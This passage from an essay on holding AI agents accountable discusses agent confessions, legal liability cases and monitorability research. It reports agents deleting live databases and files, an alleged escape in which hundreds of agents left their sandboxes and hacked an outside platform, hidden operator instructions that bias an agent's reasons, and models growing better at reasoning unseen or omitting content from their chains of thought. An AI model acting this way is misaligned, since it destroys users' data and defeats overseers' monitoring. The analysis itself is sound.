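A confession can also admit too much. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could trust the PocketOS agent to divide the blame, and its writer adds that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. The agent blamed only itself, but it could delete the database only because a key gave it far too much access and Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. An agent like Ash, which kept making concessions to an angry stranger, would be a poor judge of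 its share of the blame for a failure.

### Reasons that change with the configuration

The kind of reason a model gives depends partly on who configured it. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to choose an action in each of 100 dilemmas and explain it. In half of the dilemmas, a personal assistant discovers a secret its user is keeping from someone close and must conceal or reveal it.

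Nguyen and colleagues compared each model as released with two versions that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on narrow sets of examples. One set contained human-written rules about fairness and cheating, and the other inverted those rules. They also tried each version with standing instructions to follow norms or to break them. Two researchers then sorted a sample of the explanations without knowing which version had produced them.

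With no extra instructions, 40% of the sampled explanations from the released version of Llama 3.2 cited safety rules and another 40% cited moral principles. In the version trained on inverted rules, 85% appealed to self-interest, for example to protect someone's reputation. Instructions to break norms also raised the released version's appeals to self-interest to 85%, without changing its weights. Under instructions that favoured honesty and fairness, every explanation from every version of Llama cited moral principles. Training had less effect on another model, Qwen 3.5. About 70% of its explanations still appealed to moral principles after training on the inverted rules.

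These results show that a company could change the reasons its agent gives by adding a few lines that users never see. A booking company might tell its agent to justify every purchase by the customer's convenience, and the agent would probably do so even when a commission had affected the choice. The results don't show that the explanations were unfaithful, because the altered versions also acted differently, and their reasons may have changed along with their actions.

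Nguyen and colleagues also measured how explicitly each response stated and followed its own position. The versions trained on inverted rules scored highest. This is bad for users because a clear and consistent defence of a bad action is harder to challenge than a muddled excuse, which invites further questions.

### Less written reasoning to read

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is usually better evidence than a confession. But users have limited access to this reasoning, since some products show them a summary instead, and it may be becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people see what AI agents are doing are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster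 than they had expected.

One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. Comparing a $640 fare with a $910 one is easier than either, so such a model could plausibly choose a ticket without leaving any written trace of the reason.

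Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought, and took this as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text also reason better without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase their control over what they write. The researchers consider these measures imperfect, but expect models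 to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Developers could resist the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's later output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning they had first made less revealing. But the reasoning may still not fully answer a user's question, because reasoning that ends "so I will buy the $640 fare" predicts the purchase perfectly even if it never mentions the airline's label.

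### Rerunning the purchase

A user can check an agent's explanation against its repeated choices, which can also show whether the risk of cancellation guides the agent. Suppose she asked for a ticket by noon, and the agent says it bought the $640 fare because of that deadline.

She switches off payment and has the agent choose ten times, each time giving it the input it had just before the purchase, including the saved search results. Then she replaces the sentence about noon with a harmless one of similar length and has the agent choose ten more times. Each run starts afresh so that the agent can't see its earlier choices.

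| Buys with the deadline | Buys without it | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The explanation fails, since the agent buys the ticket just as often without the deadline |
| 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Not much, because chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The deadline matters, because chance would produce this gap about 0.3% of the time |

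Ten runs can be too few to detect a modest effect. An agent that buys the ticket in nine of ten runs without the deadline might do so only 60% of the time in the long run. A user who gets this result but suspects a small effect needs more runs.

Wang and colleagues apply the same method to incidents in the news. They rebuild each incident offline in two versions, one with the reported cause and one without it, and run current models on both. In the Replit deletion, the reported cause was that the agent's development work and the live site used the same database. When rerun, models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with a shared database and in none of the 15 with a separate one. Across 108 such rebuilds, each of the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the reported cause and in at most 1% without it.

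These tests check causes that people proposed, but they would work equally well for an agent's own explanation. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A researcher could rebuild the situation, run copies of the agent in it, and tell half of them plainly that the storage also holds the live database. If those copies delete the storage as often as the others do, a mistaken guess does not explain the deletion.

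Many mistakes happen in far fewer than nine in ten runs, so reproducing them can take more reruns. If an agent makes a mistake in 25% of runs, ten reruns still have about a 6% chance of all going well. Wang and colleagues calculate that even when none of 15 sessions ends in harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 20%.

### What the rerun cannot show

The test measures a tendency, so it cannot establish what happened on one occasion. In the third result, the agent buys the ticket 90% of the time with the deadline and 20% without it. If the deadline never prevents a purchase, about (0.9 − 0.2)/0.9, or 78%, of the purchases made under a deadline would not have happened without it. The user's purchase was probably one of these, but it could have been among the remaining 22%.

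The first result is also weaker evidence if the agent had two sufficient reasons. Perhaps it buys a ticket whenever there is a deadline or the fare is under $700. Removing the deadline would then change nothing, even if the deadline prompted the original purchase. The user could check for this by raising the fare to $800 and running the agent again with and without the deadline. The agent would still have misled her if it had said it wouldn't have bought the ticket without the deadline.

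An explanation that passes may still be a lucky guess. To test whether the agent knows why it acted, a researcher could collect its explanations for, say, 40 purchases, have another model guess the reasons from the same logs, and check both sets by rerunning the agent. If 28 of the agent's explanations passed and 27 of the other model's did, the agent would have shown little special insight into its own choices. That may not matter to this user, who can use a correct explanation even if the agent guessed it.

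The rerun also requires the same model and the same record. If the developer has updated the model since the purchase, the user is testing a different agent from the one that bought the ticket. As in any trial run, the agent may also choose differently if it detects that payment is disabled. Most users can't restore a saved input unless the product lets them.

### What an unfaithful explanation is still good for

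An unfaithful explanation can still point to things worth checking. The PocketOS agent said it never read Railway's documentation, so an investigator can search the log for entries showing that it did. If there are none, the investigator has reliable evidence for the statement, even though the agent is an unreliable source. The investigator should also check the log for anything the agent left out, since its confession did not mention the access key.

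Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that even a post-hoc rationale is an account people can audit, because in Bovens's picture of accountability the forum judges the explanation the actor offers, not hidden processes. Voters treat a politician's speech in much this way. But if they discover that he gave a false reason, they usually hold that against him too, which they could not do if only the offered explanation counted. In a philosophy article on the reasons language models give, Muhammad warns institutions against treating such explanations as meeting the demands of accountability.

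An explanation may be more useful as a commitment about the future. Muhammad discusses the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a claim's meaning depends on what follows from it and what it rules out. An agent that blames a deadline for its purchase has implied that it will look for a refundable ticket when it has no deadline. If the software saves this commitment, the user can hold the agent to it whether or not the deadline caused the first purchase. But a false reason may still lead to a useless commitment. If the agent bought the first ticket because of its low price, giving it more time will not prevent another wrong ticket.

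Wang and colleagues found that the effect of such a note depends heavily on its content. Restating a rule or noting only the bare fact left most of the harm in place. A warning that named both the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models, to 2% of sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers added the warning after every tool reply, so a single line in a memory file may be less effective.

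Most of the PocketOS confession restates rules. The agent had apparently been given one of them, a capitalised rule against guessing, before it deleted anything. The confession's most useful sentence is probably the one about not checking whether systems shared the storage. Crane could use it to write a warning that deleting a staging volume may also delete his customers' bookings, and the warning would be useful whatever the agent's real reason was.

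## When a company answers for the agent

PocketOS got its data back from its hosting company, Railway, and the AI agent's confession did not help recover it. One might conclude that an AI agent need not answer for itself, because users can question, sue and abandon the company behind it. Similarly, if a junior lawyer at a large law firm misses a deadline and then leaves, the firm still has to answer to the client.

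Companies also lose money when they pay damages, and they mind losing it, so V in the deterrence condition is clearly above zero for them. The same may not be true of AI agents.

The user with the $640 ticket might complain to the company that sells her agent. Its staff would read the log and find that the software dropped her refund rule from a long input. The company would then pay her and repair the software, and the agent would stop making that mistake. Kun's diagram shows much the same sequence. But the company could also pay her and leave the software alone, repair the software and refuse to pay, or do neither.

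### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case of a company answering for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over an airline ticket.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduction, and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel.

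An Air Canada employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt paid about $1,640 in Canadian dollars for the two flights, applied for the refund within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

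Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" (his phrase, not the airline's) responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

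Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The fares and taxes he lists give a loss of $670.88, so errors in the addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

This route got the claimant paid, though it took 15 months and persistence on his part. It is less clear whether the ruling changed the chatbot, because Air Canada had noted the fault a year earlier and Rivers ordered it only to pay. Rivers also did not decide whether a company can escape liability by contract. Air Canada said its terms protected it but never produced them, and a company that does produce its contract might do better.

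The case also differs from the user's in a more basic way, because the chatbot acted for the airline, as a ticket clerk would, and never for Moffatt. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that agency law should bind businesses to such chatbots' promises, since businesses choose and monitor the chatbots, while customers can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. That is persuasive for someone like Moffatt, but the same reasoning favours the airline in the case of the $640 ticket. The user chose the agent that placed the order and paid with her card, and the airline could not tell that she had asked for something else.

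### What agency law requires

Agency law also gives principals rights against their agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to tell the principal what she would want to know. He must keep her money separate from his own and account for what he has received and spent. She can withdraw his authority whenever she likes, although she may owe him damages if doing so breaks a contract. These duties are close to what a representative owes under the accountability view. A human travel agent who bought the wrong ticket would have to tell the user without being asked, and could not insist on keeping the job.

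The Restatement does not extend these duties to software. It reserves the role of agent for persons, who can have legal rights and duties, and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. US statutes on electronic commerce do use the term "electronic agents". Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that these statutes make contracts binding even when no human reviews them, and that the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent that contract law needs. They want the law to attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals without making the system a legal person. This gives the airline someone to bill, but the user still has no agent with a duty to account to her.

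In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a job applicant pursue the claim that Workday, whose software screened applications, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. On that theory, the agent was the company, not its software.

### An agent that shops for its user

*Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the question in its title remains wide open. An important ruling on an agent that works for its own user came from a lawsuit brought by a shop. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which never took effect because Perplexity appealed. On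 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's servers. They concluded that it was probably the user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Their conclusion depended partly on how the assistant works. According to the passage of the opinion in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send that computer instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer connects to Amazon.

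In a narrow ruling, the judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a tort claim. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon can still enforce its terms against them. The law may treat a user whose agent breaks a shop's rules as having broken them herself.

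Other suits from 2026 concern harm to outsiders. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four groups sue five AI companies, alleging that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this for days. The plaintiffs are not suing as users, but the allegation, if true, matters to users too, because a company cannot explain conduct it has not noticed.

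### Where the route breaks

If the user claims her $640 from the company that sells the agent, the contract may limit what she can get. Goryachev cites an insurance-industry report that found AI vendors' contracts capping damages at 12 months of fees. If she pays $20 a month, such a cap would limit her to $240. Consumer law in some countries restricts terms like this, but she might have to go to court to benefit from it.

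She may not know which company to blame either. One company may have trained the model, another may sell the agent, and others may run the fare search and the payment system. Fortune (2026) describes a scheme in which the retailer records the rule it checked and the outcome, the payment service keeps a matching reference, the provider keeps the user's instruction, and the user gets a receipt in plain language. These records would give her a much better chance of finding out whose system failed, because without them the model's developer and the search tool's owner can each blame the other's system.

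A user's bank may not help her if an agent misreads her preferences. PYMNTS points out that she may call the charge unauthorised while the bank calls it valid. Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, examines the same problem in UK payment law, focusing on consent and customer identity checks. If the user approved the $640 payment with her fingerprint, she will have trouble arguing that she never consented.

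Some losses are hard to price. A law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking a Claude agent to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The agent admitted it had been careless, but it could hardly compensate the professor for a year's work.

Even a user with a good claim has little leverage alone. Suppose a fault causes 10,000 users to buy a wrong ticket for $640, and repairing it would cost the company $500,000. If all of them claimed successfully, the company would owe $6.4 million, so it would repair the fault. If only 3% did, it would owe $192,000 and save money by not repairing it. About 8% of the users would have to claim for the repair to be worth its cost. If the contract capped damages at $240 per user, about 21% would have to claim.

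Customers may also leave the company, but switching takes time and money. Kun notes that car companies cannot refuse official inspections, and makers of network equipment submit to testing because nobody buys a device that won't work with others. He thinks neither the law nor the market puts reliable pressure of this kind on AI companies.

A government can apply more pressure than a user. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' access to outside systems, seeking $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a state could collect that much for each of the 10,000 wrong tickets, the company would owe $25 million without any user making a claim. But an attorney general is unlikely to take up a booking error, and even if one did, the company would answer to the state rather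 than the user.

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision if a machine alone made it and it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's AI Act gives people a similar right when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision with such effects on them. These rights mainly protect people such as loan applicants. They fit an agent's own user poorly, because she chose the system and it made the decision on her behalf. Flight booking is also not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A non-refundable purchase does affect her legally, so she might ask for an explanation under the GDPR, but she would probably do better to use that law to request a copy of her personal data in the agent's log.

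### When the sanction falls on someone else

Hu and Rong object that even a company that pays in full is sanctioned for a decision it did not make. They draw on the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a human close to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control.

Hu and Rong's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her first as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Uber had disabled the emergency braking during testing to prevent erratic behaviour. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, while Uber faced no criminal liability. Vasquez bore some responsibility, since US investigators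 found that she had been looking at her phone, but she had no part in designing the system that misclassified Herzberg.

They see the same structure in Moffatt's case, because Air Canada could not intervene as the chatbot replied. They also describe the chatbot as a language model that made up a policy, though Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system it was. The comparison with Vasquez seems strained, because Air Canada chose the chatbot, could have checked its answers against the airline's own web page, and could change it afterwards. A user is more likely to end up as a crumple zone. If she approves 40 purchases a month, she will probably read few of them closely, yet her approval may make her responsible for the $640 ticket.

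Hu and Rong are right that the payment does nothing to the model that picked the fare. They infer that it deters weakly because the threat doesn't reach the model, where the decision is made. But a railway company that pays for accidents has a reason to repair its signals, even though signals can't be deterred. Their objection shows that the AI agent hasn't answered for anything when the company pays, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that making companies pay won't improve their agents.

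Hu and Rong do not propose to excuse companies from responsibility. Until agents can meet their four conditions for receiving consequences, they would restrict high-stakes work to agents with a human principal who has meaningful control, which means being able to intervene as fast as the agent acts. The principal must also be able to stop the agent and be liable in proportion to the control they actually have. In the flight case, the user controls little beyond approving the payment. Under proportional liability, she might bear part of the loss if the approval screen clearly showed the refund terms, and none of it if the screen hid them. Real-time control is a much stricter requirement, which no user of a fast booking agent could meet and few would want to.

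### The duty to justify an agenda

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, respond to this difficulty by having someone exercise control before the agent acts. That person gives the agent an agenda, which sets out its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must consult a human. Afterwards she reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda.

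Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group leader who has an AI agent manage her correspondence. Each meeting request it declines seems sensible to refuse, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The students can demand that the group leader justify this, even if she set the agenda carefully and could not have foreseen the pattern. Baum and colleagues call her duty to answer strict because, like strict liability in law, it does not depend on fault. She may still have a good excuse and deserve no blame.

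Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader may have had no opportunity to prevent a particular refusal, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that kind of harm.

This duty often fails to support the accountability view, because the user usually sets the agent's agenda and so must herself answer to others, such as the students. The user with the $640 ticket would have only herself to question if she had given her agent no rule about refunds, but she did give it one. Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable when a user sets a reasonable agenda and the system fails to follow it. The same reasoning should apply when a company adds instructions without telling her. If it tells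 the agent to favour airlines that pay commission, it has set part of the agenda and owes her a justification for that part.

Baum and colleagues add that the right to an answer remains even when nobody can give a technical explanation. So a company could not refuse to answer on the grounds that nobody can read the model's weights. It would still have to say what precautions it took, or admit that it took too few. One party's duty to answer also does not reduce another's, so the developer could not send the user away because the seller owes her an answer too. Compensation is different because somebody has to decide who pays how much, and Baum and colleagues leave that question open.

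### Money attached to the agent

A fund or an insurance policy could pay the user before anyone settles which company was at fault. The philosopher Christian List, who compares AI systems to group agents such as companies, and others have suggested attaching money or insurance to the AI system itself. Leibo and colleagues take their model from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and have it sold to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize the money an AI agent uses to operate. Their proposal is mainly for agents without an owner, such as one that keeps earning enough to pay for its servers after its owner has died. A user who can identify the company behind her agent needs this less, but she might still prefer a quick payment to a dispute among four companies.

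Insurance would also make careless agents more expensive to insure. If a wrong booking costs $200 on average, cover for an agent that gets 5% of bookings wrong should cost about $10 a booking, before the insurer's expenses and profit. For an agent that gets 40% wrong, it should cost about $80. Users could compare premiums before choosing an agent, and companies would have a reason to reduce errors. But the agent itself would not have answered to the user. It might not mind losing its money, and an insurer that pays $640 does not have to tell the user why the agent bought the ticket.

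### Whether the company is the representative

Suppose the company explains the purchase as well as anyone can, pays the user, fixes the software and lets her leave whenever she wants. On the accountability view, the company then looks like her representative. The AI agent would be the company's instrument, as a booking computer is a travel agency's, and it would no longer matter that the agent can't answer to her.

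But a company can answer for a product without representing the person who bought it. For example, a fridge maker may have to compensate a customer for spoiled food. So we need to know whether the company bought the ticket on the user's behalf or only supplied the tool she used to buy it.

The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant as the user's tool, at least under one statute. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had raised another possibility at the hearing, that the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. A user with a tool acts for herself and nobody represents her, but if Perplexity enters with her key, it acts on her behalf and could owe her an account of what it did.

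On the accountability view, it should not matter much whose computer connects to the shop. If the company moved the browser onto its own servers, a court might decide that the company was now accessing Amazon, but the same model would still compare the same fares for the same person. The company's promises to her seem more relevant. If it promises only software that works as described, it is a seller. But if it agrees to manage her bookings, report how it spent her money and stop when she tells it to, it has accepted the duties of an agent, and she can hold it to them whatever software it uses.

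A company answering for the agent could justify its standing instructions and its choice of model, but it would still have trouble explaining why the agent bought a particular ticket. A travel agency can ask the clerk who chose the fare. The company must examine the log, ask the agent or rerun the purchase. It can do these things more easily than the user can, but it faces the same doubts about the results.

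The user would still gain something, because agency law also requires loyalty. A human travel agent may not secretly take a commission from the airline on a client's ticket. If the company were legally the user's agent, the same rule would forbid it from profiting from a hidden instruction to favour airlines that pay.
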